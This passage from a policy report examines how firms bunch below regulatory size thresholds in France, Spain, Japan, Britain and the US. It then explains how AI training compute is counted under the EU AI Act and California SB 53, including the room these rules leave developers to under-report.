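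The 2.3% figure depends on an assumption about how quickly the returns to hiring diminish as a firm grows. Other values that economists have used give estimates from 0.7% to 5.9%. The cost also differs by sector, from 0.8% in business services to 3.5% in transport.

Changes in firms' sizes over time are also consistent with firms staying below the threshold. Of the firms with 49 employees, 12% were the same size the next year, compared with 4% of firms with 47 employees and 2% of those with 52. About 550 firms a year grew past 49 employees, while about 700 grew past 47.

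The study is often cited for its estimate that the regulations cost France 3.4% of GDP. About 1.3 points of this are the cost of compliance, which the study counts as pure waste. It found no sign that workers valued the protections enough to accept lower pay above the threshold. The other 2.1 points are lost output, mostly because French wages cannot fall enough to offset the new cost, and unemployment rises as a result. If wages were fully flexible, output would fall by only 0.02% and the total loss would be 1.3%. In the main estimate, about 2.9% of firms stay at 49 workers to avoid the duties and 10.2% pay to comply.

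### Declared staff and actual staff

The peak at 49 is clearest in the tax files, where employers state their own headcount. Garicano and colleagues also counted employees using French payroll records, which have data on each worker. The drop at 50 still appeared in those records but was less clear, and it was even weaker when they counted full-time equivalents. Their estimate of the cost per worker hardly changed between sources, but their estimate of the fixed cost did.

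Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, report that the peak in the number of firms at 49 employees and the lasting drop above it appear when employers declare their size to the tax authorities, but not when researchers reconstruct it from individual social-security data. They conclude from this mismatch that a large proportion of employers manipulate the headcount they declare.

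Garicano and colleagues doubted that cheating by firms could explain much. Employers who lied risked heavy fines and prison, and in 2009 the state employed 2,190 inspectors, about one for every hundred firms with ten or more employees. Workers with a contract, health cover and pension rights are also hard to hide. But an employer with 52 workers can register them all for social security and still write 49 on its tax return. According to *Les entreprises sous-déclarent leur effectif à 49 salariés* (2022), a policy brief by Askenazy's team at the French public-policy institute IPP, firms in practice comply with the duties that apply to their declared headcount, whatever the real one is. Detection then depends on whether anyone compares the two filings.

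They also argued that firms below the threshold change in ways they have no reason to misreport. Investment per worker and productivity are both unusually high just below 50 employees, as they would be if capable firms were buying machines instead of hiring. But under-reporting would produce much the same pattern, because both measures depend on the reported number of workers. A firm that declares 49 of its 52 employees appears to invest 6% more per worker than it does. The evidence on working time is better, since France records hours for each worker separately. Annual hours per worker rise from about 1,650 to 1,710 just below the threshold, which suggests that some firms do ask existing staff to work longer.

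Some of the mismatch between files may also have innocent causes. The duties that begin at 50 employees come from four different legal codes, which count employees in slightly different ways. The tax figure is an average of four quarter-end headcounts, so a firm can truthfully declare 49 employees and have 51 at work on 31 December. Economists had known of the discrepancy since at least 2010 but could not fully explain it.

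More recent figures support Askenazy and colleagues on the peak. France Stratégie (2025), a policy institute attached to the prime minister, examined social-security declarations from 2015 and 2022, which it considers complete and of good quality. It found no marked accumulation of firms just below the thresholds in either year. It did find more firms than expected with 30 to 50 employees, and these firms grew slightly more slowly than others. This is consistent with a real response to the threshold in which managers put off expansion long before they reach it, so no spike appears at 49 employees.

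The lasting drop above 50 is harder to confirm because the two teams disagree on whether it appears in the payroll records. This matters because the estimates of the 2.3% tax and the GDP loss both depend on the drop. A structural model can also produce a drop that isn't visible in the data. If the true distribution curves gently downwards and the model allows only a straight line with a break at 50, its estimate of the law's effect will include some of the curvature.

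Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier (2010), in *How much do legal size-contingent thresholds impact the size distribution*, studied firm growth rather than the peak. They measured how often French firms of each size expand, smoothed out the dips near the thresholds at 10, 20 and 50 employees, and calculated the distribution of sizes that would eventually result. Without the dips, the share of firms with fewer than ten employees would fall by 0.4 percentage points, and the shares with 10 to 19 and with 20 to 250 would each rise by 0.2. They call the effect statistically significant but small. Their method treats the regulations as a fixed cost, so it leaves out the permanent cost per worker that produces most of the loss in the later study.

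A firm can also stay small on paper by dividing itself into several companies. Insee, the French statistical office, reports that firms form groups more often just below 50 employees. Garicano and colleagues found that the break at 50 was less pronounced when they added up the employees of each group. They also found it among independent firms, so splitting can't be the whole explanation.

The French evidence as a whole suggests that firms made modest changes to their actual size and large changes to the size they reported. Much of the sharp peak that made the threshold famous came from what employers wrote on their tax returns.

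### Italy and India

Italy's Workers' Statute of 1970 gave workers much stronger protection against dismissal in firms with more than 15 employees, until a reform in 2012 greatly weakened this protection. Schivardi and Torrini (2008), in *Identifying the effects of firing restrictions through size-contingent differences in regulation*, followed firms and their employees and found that a firm close to the threshold was about 2 percentage points less likely to grow in a given year. They calculated that the long-run effect on the distribution of firm sizes was modest.

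Garicano and colleagues note that studies of Portugal, Sri Lanka and India have also found slower growth below a threshold with little visible bunching. They suggest that overlapping regulations, uneven enforcement or poor employment data may hide the effect. Portugal, for instance, has so many thresholds that firms have no single size at which to bunch. The absence of bunching is therefore weak evidence that a rule costs firms nothing.

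The response is much larger at India's 10-worker threshold, where several labour and industrial regulations begin to apply. The 2005 Economic Census shows a noticeable drop in the number of establishments at that size. *Labor Regulations and the Cost of Corruption* (Amirapu and Gechter, 2020) combines this drop with a model of how firms choose their size and estimates that the regulations raise the cost of each unit of labour by 35%. The paper reports that the estimate holds when allowing for possible misreporting by firms and data collectors.

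Paperwork alone seems unlikely to add a third to a firm's labour costs. The estimated costs are higher where firms are more exposed to corruption and lower in states that had improved their inspection rules. Amirapu attributes the costs to inspectors who extort bribes, according to the University of Kent, where he works. A firm that stays at nine workers may therefore be avoiding the inspector more than the law. This is a correlation across places, and corrupt states may differ in other ways, but it is a good reason to distrust any estimate of K based on the statute alone.

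India also has an employment protection law that applies to manufacturing plants with 100 or more workers, but plants do not cluster just below that size. Firms in the same country can react strongly to one threshold and hardly at all to another.

### From headcount to training compute

The French case suggests that firms may misreport their size to avoid a compliance cost that is too low to justify actually staying small. Few firms would turn away a worker they needed just to save €6,700 a year, but reporting 49 workers instead of 51 is easy and carries little risk if nobody checks. Likewise, the estimated compliance costs of the American state laws are mostly too low to justify a large cut in compute, but they could justify spending a few hours finding operations to leave out of the total. However, a large AI developer has more to lose from exposure than a French firm with 51 staff, since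 journalists and former employees take an interest in it.

A works council's budget rises with the payroll, so French firms bear a cost for each additional employee above 50. In the notch model, the cost of crossing a compute threshold is a lump sum. The 2.3% tax and the loss of GDP therefore have no close counterpart in the compute laws. The peak just below the threshold does have one, but it is also the French finding that depends most on who counts the employees.

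Employers also tend to stay near a threshold for longer than AI developers do. Hiring many people at once is expensive, and Garicano and colleagues use this to explain why some growing firms spend a year or two in the unattractive range just above 50 employees. A developer chooses how much compute to use for each model, so it can go from 9 × 10^25 operations to 3 × 10^26 from one model to the next if it has the chips.

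Researchers would also find it much harder to detect a response to a compute threshold. In the invented example above, chance would almost never produce 180 extra firms. But with only a few dozen large AI models, a smooth curve might predict two models just below a threshold, and four or more would appear there by chance about one time in seven. Measurement error can also hide a response. Garicano and colleagues estimate that recorded headcount is typically off by about 12%, and show that an error of around 50% on the same logarithmic scale would make the break at 50 almost impossible to see. An outsider whose estimates of training compute were routinely off by a factor of 1.6 could therefore miss even widespread bunching.

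French researchers discovered the under-reporting only because two sets of records existed for the same workers. An employee has a contract and a social-security record, and can be asked where she works. The state has no such independent record of training compute. The developer estimates the total itself and files nothing if the estimate is below an American threshold.

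## How firms respond to tax and disclosure thresholds

France's 50-employee threshold mostly adds to a firm's costs. An AI developer that crosses a compute threshold also faces more scrutiny. Several tax and disclosure thresholds also increase scrutiny. A Spanish firm that passes €6 million in revenue owes tax at the same rates as before, but auditors with more experience examine its returns. Many European private companies that pass a size limit must publish an income statement, which their competitors can read.

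### Hiding revenue from the auditors

The Spanish tax authority set up a Large Taxpayers Unit in 1995 to monitor firms with more than €6.01 million (1 billion pesetas) in annual operating revenue. Firms on both sides of the threshold file the same forms and go through the same electronic checks, which compare the sales a firm reports with the purchases its customers report. But the unit has more auditors per taxpayer, and better qualified ones, to follow up mismatches. In the notch model, K is the extra tax and trouble a firm expects above the threshold, where it can hide less.

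In *Under the Radar*, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018) found that firms bunch below the threshold to avoid this stricter enforcement. For an earlier draft (2015), they used the accounts that firms must file with the Commercial Registry, which gave them 285,570 annual observations from 1995 to 2007 of firms with revenue between €3 million and €9 million. They applied the bunching estimator to reported revenue and found that it fell by an average of €94,000, or about 1.6%.

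That average includes many firms that did not respond. A firm with revenue between €6 million and €6.1 million could avoid the unit by reporting slightly less, yet the draft's estimates imply that about two-thirds of the expected number of firms remained in that range. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez infer that adjusting is costly for these firms. By their estimate, the firms that did respond cut reported revenue by between €276,000 and €520,000, or 4.6% to 8.7%.

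The researchers looked at costs as a share of revenue to find out whether firms sold less or only reported less. A firm that holds back its output is more productive than ordinary firms of the same size, so it needs fewer materials and workers for each euro of sales. If many such firms were just below the threshold, cost shares would be unusually low there and would jump above it. A firm that hides revenue still has the costs of a larger business, so its cost shares look too high. Some firms may also overstate their materials to claim more tax credits and understate their wages to save payroll tax.

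| Response | Materials as a share of revenue, on crossing | Wages as a share of revenue, on crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Firms sell less | Rises | Rises |
| Firms hide revenue | Falls | Falls |
| Firms hide revenue and misreport costs | Falls | Rises |
| Observed | Falls from almost 80% to 78% | Rises from 10% to 11% |

The observed pattern matches evasion, and the draft concludes that a real response alone could not have produced it, though a mixture is still possible. Taxable profit also jumps at the threshold, from 5% of revenue to 6%, and the gap persists among firms far from €6 million. This suggests that firms below the threshold misreport more, whether or not they are trying to avoid the unit. Some of the jump in cost shares probably reflects this difference, so the jump is a less precise guide to what the bunching firms did.

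### Size that is easy to change or hard to check

One might expect the largest response from firms whose revenue is hardest to verify. In Spain, these include businesses such as restaurants, whose customers often pay cash and have no reason to keep a receipt. A metal manufacturer's revenue is easier to verify because it sells to other companies, which record each purchase to claim tax credits.

The manufacturers responded more than retailers. The average cut in reported revenue was €154,000 in metal manufacturing, €161,000 in transport and €203,000 in specialised construction, compared with €95,000 in restaurants and hotels and €81,000 in retail, according to the article's online appendix (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2017). Across 16 sectors, the cut was about €7,200 smaller for every additional 10 percentage points of sales that went to final consumers (€5,200 in the 2015 draft). That share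 accounts for only 29% of the variation between sectors, but the relationship persists among larger firms alone.

The economists argue that auditors need a paper trail to follow. A restaurant can hide cash from a skilled auditor almost as well as from an overworked one, so it loses little by entering the unit. A light check may miss a manufacturer's false figures that a thorough one would catch. The important factor in Spain seems to be how much more the authorities can verify once a firm has crossed the threshold.

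The study also compares firms' fear of auditors with their desire for a lower tax rate. Firms with revenue below a limit that changed over the years paid 30% corporate income tax instead of 35% on their first €90,121 of taxable profit, later €120,202. Firms did not bunch at this limit except in 2004, when it coincided with the threshold for the Large Taxpayers Unit. The lower rate saved a firm at most about €4,500 a year at first and €6,000 later, and few firms with millions in revenue would turn down business for that. The comparison therefore reveals less about the fear of auditors than it seems to, although the 2015 draft describes the lack of reaction to such a large tax cut as remarkable.

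The distribution of Spanish firms by revenue has a modest spike at €4.75 million, one of the limits for a compulsory audit by a private accounting firm. The audit costs €10,000 to €30,000 a year, and a firm needs it only if it exceeds two of three limits for two years running: €4.75 million in revenue, €2.4 million in assets and 50 employees. A firm can avoid the audit by staying within the other two limits, whatever its revenue, so the spike probably understates the response to the audit requirement.

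Bernard, Burgstahler and Kaya (2018), in *Size management by European private firms to minimize proprietary costs of disclosure*, studied firms near the size limits above which they must publish an income statement. They estimate that at least 8% of firms near these limits keep their size down, and that the average such firm gives up more than 6% of its assets. Several determinants of proprietary costs (the harm to a firm when rivals or customers learn its business secrets) predict which firms do this. This supports the idea that disclosure itself can be a large part of K.

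A firm with €5 million in assets that stays 6%, or €300,000, smaller loses only the profit it would have made on that €300,000. A firm can also reduce the assets on its balance sheet without changing its operations. For example, if it uses spare cash to repay a loan just before its financial year ends, both the cash and the debt disappear from its accounts. The 6% figure alone doesn't show whether a firm repaid a loan early or decided not to build a factory.

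American companies can change their size in a similar way. Many US disclosure and governance rules apply once a company's public float, the market value of the shares held by outside investors, exceeds a fixed amount, such as $75 million. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory costs of being public*, found significant bunching at three of these thresholds. According to Columbia Business School, they compared the distribution of company sizes with that in the years before the regulations. Unlike fitting a curve, this method needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it assumes that nothing else changed near the threshold.

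Xiao says companies stay below thresholds by changing their ratio of debt to equity. For example, a company can borrow money and buy back some of its shares, which lowers its float while its products and workforce stay the same. This is a real change in how the company finances itself, but it need not reduce the activity the regulation is meant to cover.

Estimated compliance costs for the three rules in the published article start at 1.2% of market value. An earlier draft, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), put the total cost of various disclosure and governance rules at 4.1% of the median company's market value, which is $8.2 million for a company worth $200 million. These estimates depend on how much it costs a company to hold its float down. If buybacks cost almost nothing, even a cheap rule could cause many companies to cluster just below the threshold, so overestimating the cost of buybacks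 would also mean overestimating the cost of the rule.

Public float is fairly easy to verify because stock markets publish share prices, so the US study shows that firms can bunch even when outsiders can check their size, as long as they can adjust it. In Spain, firms in the most traceable sectors bunched the most, which weakens the claim that hard-to-check quantities produce larger responses. None of these studies varies how easily a firm can change its size while keeping the cost of the duties constant, so comparisons between them are only suggestive.

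The firms made small cuts, at most about 9% of revenue in Spain and on average a little over 6% of assets in Europe. In the notch model, a developer that cuts its compute by 6% to stop at 10^26 operations loses only about $200,000. If developers respond on the same scale as these firms, the threshold will affect only those planning to use between 10^26 and about 1.1 × 10^26 operations.

### Splitting a company in two

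A company can also keep growing but split into parts that are each below the threshold. Onji (2009), in *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds*, studied how large Japanese firms "masquerade" as several small ones to keep a tax privilege.

Japan introduced a value-added tax (VAT) of 3% in April 1989. A company normally owes the tax it collects on its sales minus the tax it has paid on its purchases. Companies with annual sales of up to ¥500 million, about $3.3 million, could use a simplified scheme that in most industries assumed purchases to be 80% of sales. The size test used sales from two years earlier. If s is a company's sales and v is the true share of value added in them, the scheme gave it a yearly benefit of

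B = 0.03 × s × (v − 0.2)

A manufacturer with v = 0.35 and sales of ¥500 million gained ¥2.25 million a year, or about $15,000. If its sales stayed above the threshold, it lost the whole amount. But if a company with ¥1 billion in sales split into two equal companies, each could claim the benefit.

Onji (2006), a draft, uses an annual survey of publicly traded companies and their domestic subsidiaries, covering about 14,800 corporations a year. Onji compared the distribution of sales in the 1988 and 1990 financial years and adjusted for changes in characteristics such as industry, age and workforce. The density of companies at ¥500 million rose by 12.4%, and almost all of this rise remained after the adjustment. The density fell between about ¥560 million and ¥1.08 billion, where a company could split in two and bring both halves under or close to the threshold. As a check, Onji ran the same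 tests on data from 1998 and 2000, when there was no threshold at ¥500 million, and found no significant change.

The distribution of sales cannot show how companies stayed below the threshold. They might have turned customers away, falsely booked sales to a sister company, or split into smaller companies. To test for splitting, Onji examined 7,619 subsidiaries that 1,842 parent companies founded between 1985 and 1998. If groups were splitting to save tax, more of their new subsidiaries should have been small. He estimates that tax avoidance explains 10.7% to 12.7% of the corporations that these groups founded between July 1988 and March 1991.

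Japan was in an investment boom at the time, and companies of all kinds were founding subsidiaries. Onji therefore studied the proportion of new subsidiaries that were small, rather than the number, and controlled for industry and growth. The estimate still assumes that nothing else raised that proportion in the same months. The response came mainly from groups with smaller parent companies, as one would expect if a $15,000 benefit matters more to them. More surprisingly, the distribution of sales did not shift more in industries with more to gain, perhaps because their businesses are harder to divide.

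Japanese law had provisions against splitting companies, but they were easy to avoid. The tax authority combined a new company with its parent only if it met conditions on how the parent had financed it, who owned its shares and what business it was in. A subsidiary in a different industry category counted separately.

The trucking group S-Line founded a subsidiary in November 1988, as the VAT bill was passing the lower house. The subsidiary had the same representative, address and telephone number as a delivery company already in the group. Together the two had sales of ¥529 million, so as a single company they would have been ¥29 million over the threshold. Onji could not see the group's tax records, but the two companies' industry categories differed and the group held less than half of the voting shares, so he concludes that the authority probably taxed them separately. He estimates that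 three of the group's companies gained ¥14 million between 1989 and 1991. Two of these merged in 1994, after the government reduced the benefit.

Splitting a business this way is a reporting response that doesn't require lying. The same drivers deliver the same parcels, but the law counts them as two businesses. Groups paid to register and manage the extra companies, though presumably no more than they saved. Onji estimates that splitting saved a total of ¥22 billion in 1990, or 3.4% of the revenue the government lost through its special treatment of small businesses.

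Much of the splitting happened within 18 months of the tax taking effect. It had slowed by late 1990, before the government lowered the threshold in October 1991. Onji suggests that groups had already separated the divisions that were easiest to detach, often transport.

Firms can also split to stay below Spain's threshold, which applies to each legal entity or consolidated fiscal group but not to looser corporate groups. In a consolidated fiscal group, the parent must own at least 75% of each subsidiary. The 2015 draft reports that the Spanish tax agency has documented firms that created new entities to take over part of their revenue, but it calls the evidence anecdotal and does not estimate how common this is. The study counts legal entities, so a company that split would appear as two firms below €6 million. Some of the bunching that looks like hidden revenue may therefore come from splitting.

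In both the Japanese and Spanish cases, firms split where the law does not count related companies together. Neither study compares the same threshold with and without a rule that counts them together, so the studies do not show that such a rule would stop the splitting. In France, the break at 50 employees shrinks when researchers add up each group's staff, which fits the same pattern but has the same limitation.

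### Firms that accept the duties by choice

British businesses must register for VAT once their annual turnover passes a threshold, which rose from £58,000 in 2004 to £81,000 in 2014. In *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching*, Liu, Lockwood and colleagues (2021) used linked VAT and corporation tax records from that period and found that firms bunch just below the threshold, yet almost half of the firms below it register anyway and tend to stay registered.

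Registering for VAT and staying unregistered can both make sense, because a registered firm charges VAT to its customers but can reclaim the VAT on its own purchases. Suppose a joiner has £60,000 in sales and buys £20,000 of materials, plus £4,000 of VAT at 20%. If she is not registered, that £4,000 is a cost. If she registers and sells to other registered businesses, she can add £12,000 of VAT to her invoices. Her customers reclaim it, so they are no worse off, and she gets her £4,000 back.

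Now suppose that all her customers are households and will pay no more than £60,000 in total. £10,000 of that now counts as VAT. She can deduct the £4,000 of VAT on her materials, but she has to pay the other £6,000 out of her profit. She has good reason to stay below the threshold, while a joiner who supplies building companies has good reason to register early.

The model in the 2021 article predicts that firms will tend to register voluntarily if they buy many inputs or sell mainly to businesses, and to bunch if they buy few inputs or sell mainly to households. An earlier draft, *VAT notches, voluntary registration and bunching* (Liu and Lockwood, 2016), reports that the data fit both predictions.

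The effect of competition remains uncertain because the two versions differ on it. In the 2021 model, firms that face less competition are more likely to register voluntarily, but the 2016 draft found some evidence that more competition leads to more registration and less bunching.

Firms that sell to households bunch more than other firms in Britain but less in Spain, probably because the two thresholds have different effects. Crossing the British threshold adds a tax that households cannot reclaim, whereas crossing the Spanish one adds auditors, who can do little about cash sales. But British shops and tradespeople can also hide cash sales more easily than wholesalers can. They may bunch because registration costs them more, because under-reporting is easier for them, or both. The 2016 draft describes its evidence of under-reporting as only suggestive, so it remains unclear how many firms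 actually limit their sales.

How a country collects VAT can also affect whether firms want to register. Onji notes that most countries require an invoice from a registered supplier before a customer can claim a tax credit, so business customers tend to avoid unregistered suppliers. Japan instead calculated the credit from a company's accounts, so its small firms did not face this pressure from customers.

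British customers thus value registration because it lets them recover tax. That is a narrower benefit than the confidence a buyer might have in a supplier that regulators watch closely, which none of these studies measures. According to Columbia Business School, American companies cross a disclosure threshold when access to capital markets and easier trading in their shares are worth more than the cost of the rules. They accept the duties in order to grow, so they should not be counted as firms that want to be regulated.

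An AI developer below the threshold of 10^26 operations can likewise choose to publish a safety framework and describe its tests. Doing so does not let its business customers reclaim tax, so the incentive would have to come from customers who want the information or trust the developer more for providing it. Without such customers, the British evidence gives little reason to expect developers to take on these duties before they reach the threshold.

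## How the compute of a training run is measured

Each developer calculates its own training compute, and its choices about how to count can put the same training run above or below a threshold. Pistillo and colleagues found no agreed standard for the calculation.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines describe two methods for measuring training compute, one based on the hardware and the other on the model's architecture. Providers may also use any other method that is accurate enough. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

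### Counting chips and time

The hardware method uses the formula

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is the peak speed of each chip in operations per second, and U is utilisation, the average share of that peak the chips achieve. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. Heim and three co-authors, in a 2025 study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, put utilisation at 20% to 60% for language models.

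A developer that runs 30,000 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) would perform 2.56 × 10^26 operations at full speed. California's threshold for a frontier model is 10^26 operations. The training run would exceed it at 40% utilisation, with about 1.03 × 10^26 operations, but not at 38%, with about 0.97 × 10^26.

Utilisation is also the hardest of the four numbers for an outsider to find. In one of its examples, the Commission assumes 50% utilisation for a model that used 370,000 chip-hours and estimates its training compute at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If it had assumed 40%, the estimate would have been 5.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

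### Counting parameters and tokens

For large language models that use all their parameters on every token (a word or piece of a word), the architecture method has a simple form:

C ≈ 6PD

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. In the forward pass, the model processes a token by multiplying each parameter by an input and adding the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations. For each parameter, one multiplication and addition carries the error back towards earlier layers, and another calculates the parameter's adjustment. Together, the two passes take about six operations per parameter for each token.

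The figure of six operations per parameter per token applies when training adjusts every parameter. Some fine-tuning methods freeze most parameters, and each frozen one requires only about four operations per token because the developer doesn't calculate its adjustment.

D counts a token every time the model trains on it. In one of the Commission's examples, a model with 2.6 billion parameters is trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times. D is therefore about 10 trillion, and the training compute is about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Using the size of the dataset as D would give a figure 164 times too small.

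The simple formula leaves out the work of comparing each token with others in the same text, which grows with the length of the text. The omission usually makes little difference. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Heim and his co-authors report 3.8 × 10^25 from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%. Meta trained that model mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, and only about 5% of the training used texts of 131,000 tokens.

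The omission can be large for long texts. The omitted operations equal roughly n/(12w) of the 6PD total, where n is the length of the text in tokens and w is the model's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token. For a width of 16,384, that is 4% at 8,000 tokens and about two-thirds at 131,000. If a developer trained such a model only on 131,000-token texts, 6PD would leave out about 40% of the operations.

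The Commission restricts the simple formula to models that are large relative to the length of the text, but its test compares one-twelfth of that length with the number of parameters, so any model with a billion parameters passes easily. This looks like a drafting error, because the 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues that the guidelines cite compares it with the model's width. A provider that exploited the error would still have to meet the general accuracy requirement.

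### Models that use only some of their parameters

A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Heim and his co-authors therefore count only the parameters that are active for each token. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active per token, and its developer trains it on 20 trillion tokens:

| Parameters counted | Calculation | Result |
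|---|---|---|
| Active only (correct) | 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) | 6 × 10^24 |
| All (wrong) | 6 × (1 × 10^12) × (2 × 10^13) | 1.2 × 10^26 |

The correct figure is below the EU threshold, but the one based on total parameters is above California's. A developer is unlikely to overstate its own compute this way, but a journalist who knows only the total number of parameters could wrongly accuse it of hiding a frontier model. The hardware method avoids this error because idle experts use no chip time.

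As with better algorithms, a developer that switches to this design can keep a model's abilities while performing fewer operations.

### Precision and repeated work

Many chips can multiply 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, and the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, does the same in its *Issue Brief*. A developer therefore can't halve its total by moving from 16 bits to 8. If it uses the extra speed to train on more tokens, its total rises. Heim and his co-authors defend equal counting by arguing that precision makes only a marginal difference to capability when two models have used the same number of operations.

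The hardware method can still produce errors if H and U refer to different number formats. If the 30,000 chips in the example ran at 40% of their 8-bit peak, they performed about 2.05 × 10^26 operations. A developer that applied the 40% to the 16-bit peak would report half as much. If a run mixes formats and the developer can't separate them, the same study recommends using the peak speed of the smallest format, which may overstate the total.

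California counts "integer or floating-point operations", so training in integers does not lower the count there. The EU threshold refers only to floating-point operations. The Commission wants "all operations" counted equally but mentions only floating-point precision, so a developer that trained partly in integers could argue, though not strongly, that its integer operations should be left out.

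Whether to count repeated calculations is a larger source of disagreement. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, called activations. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again. A developer that recalculates all of them performs the forward pass twice, which takes eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. The Commission lets providers leave out the repeated operations. The Frontier Model Forum recommends leaving them out because they save memory without making the model more capable.

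A utilisation figure may or may not include this work. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to compute accounting, distinguishes model utilisation, which counts only useful operations, from hardware utilisation, which counts everything the chip executes. If the 40% in the example is hardware utilisation and the developer recalculated all activations, model utilisation is 30%, and the total under the Commission's rule falls from 1.03 × 10^26 to 0.77 × 10^26.

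Engineers commonly calculate model utilisation by dividing 6PD by N × L × H, the number of operations the chips could have performed at peak speed. Putting that utilisation figure back into the hardware formula returns 6PD, so the two methods agree even if P or D is wrong.

### Estimating before training and monitoring afterwards

The Commission expects a provider to estimate its cumulative training compute before the large pre-training run begins, since it has to plan the run and reserve chips by then. If the estimate meets the threshold, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. It should give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describe its method. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider should keep monitoring its actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life.

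Suppose a provider plans to train a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which would take 9 × 10^24 operations. During the run, it decides to continue to 17 trillion tokens, which would bring the total to 1.02 × 10^25. The two weeks start when it makes that decision rather than when training ends, because from that point it knows that the model will cross the threshold.

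The accuracy of an early estimate depends on when the provider makes it. According to Heim and his co-authors, a developer typically has a rough parameter count and data volume one to three months before training, tests the design in small experiments two to six weeks before, and commits the chips to a final configuration in the last two weeks. They recommend notifying at that last stage, when the estimate is reliable but most of the money is unspent. The architecture method suits this stage better because the developer chooses P and D but can only forecast utilisation.

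### The 30% margin

The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's "best judgement", it is accurate within 30% of the reported figure. A provider that reports 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used 10^25, which is the threshold. A provider that reports 1.4 × 10^25 could have used 9.8 × 10^24, which is below it.

The margin sets how accurate an estimate must be, but the duties depend on the actual total, so the threshold stays at 10^25 rather than rising to 1.3 × 10^25. Suppose a provider honestly estimates 7.7 × 10^24 and the model reaches 1.01 × 10^25. The provider had no reason to notify at the start, but the systemic-risk duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. If the provider then fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model and fine the provider.

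WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) summarises the margin as a requirement that estimates be accurate to within 30%. The Commission's wording is more lenient because it depends on what the provider believes, but the provider must document its method, assumptions and the uncertainties in the result.

### No method or margin in California

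*California SB 53* (2025) lists broad kinds of training that count towards its threshold, but it prescribes no formula, margin of error or record of the calculation. It also doesn't mention recalculating activations. If the developer in the example recalculated all its activations, it could reasonably follow the industry brief and count 0.77 × 10^26 operations, but an official who read "quantity of computing power" literally could count 1.03 × 10^26.

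The statute also covers training runs that are still under way, but it sets no date for estimating a run's compute and does not require developers to update the estimate. Its exception for reasonable statements made in good faith applies to statements about catastrophic risk and safety frameworks, so it does not provide a margin of error for compute estimates.

The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the state's page on reviewing these definitions, repeats the threshold without adding a method for measuring compute. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the department must recommend whether to change the definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell early and easily if the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. It could therefore propose a measuring standard, but its recommendations go to the legislature and do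 not change the law by themselves.

### Honest uncertainty and convenient choices

Before training, a developer may not know its total compute to within 10% or 20%. Afterward, it knows the model's parameter count and the number of tokens processed, so it can calculate the main run's compute much more accurately. The Frontier Model Forum considers approximations acceptable if together they change the total by less than 5%. A developer that claims 30% uncertainty about a finished pre-training run should have a specific reason, such as missing logs. The uncertainty is larger for synthetic data and reinforcement learning, where the rules on what to count are less clear.

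The Commission's sentence on accuracy leaves providers some room to choose a lower figure, because it doesn't require them to report their best estimate. A provider whose best estimate is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could report 9.5 × 10^24 and truthfully believe that figure accurate within 30%, since the margin extends to 1.235 × 10^25. Under the notification rule, however, that provider would still have to notify the Commission, because it can reasonably foresee that the model will cross the threshold.

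If the Commission accepted such figures anyway, a provider could bring any best estimate up to 1.3 × 10^25 down to the threshold by reporting the low end of the range, at almost no cost. In the notch model, actually cutting compute from 1.3 × 10^25 to the threshold costs about $0.4 million when a run at the threshold costs $10 million.

A developer can also calculate the total by both methods and use the lower result. Heim and his co-authors report that the two usually agree, but can differ by up to a factor of two when some of the inputs are guesses. If each method had an independent random error of 15%, always taking the lower result would give a total about 8% too low on average, whereas honest errors would fall on both sides of the true value.

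The study recommends combining the two results with the harmonic mean, which is two divided by the sum of their reciprocals. This removes the choice between them but gives more weight to the smaller one. For estimates of 8 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25, the ordinary average is 1.05 × 10^25, while the harmonic mean is 9.9 × 10^24, just below the EU threshold. The Commission did not adopt the proposal and lets providers choose their method.

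A developer that chooses a defensible method of measuring compute before it knows the result, and uses that method for every model, is at most engaging in avoidance. If a developer budgets for 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and then withholds a notification based on an estimate of 9.5 × 10^24, it is engaging in evasion, because it knows that the model will exceed the threshold.

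## Which computation counts: fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, synthetic data and distillation

A developer can measure its pre-training run accurately and still be unsure of its total computation, because modern models also depend on work outside that run, such as further training on selected examples and on text generated by other models. EU and US state rules differ on how much of this work counts.

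### Two definitions of the total

The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to cumulative training compute. According to one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory passages before its articles), this includes compute used for activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission considers a complete list of these activities impractical because developers use so many methods and change them so quickly. It therefore asks providers to count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, and gives examples of what to include and exclude.

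For the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which helps to identify general-purpose models, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. This probably excludes compute used to generate synthetic data in advance, so the same model can have a smaller total for the lower threshold than for the higher one.

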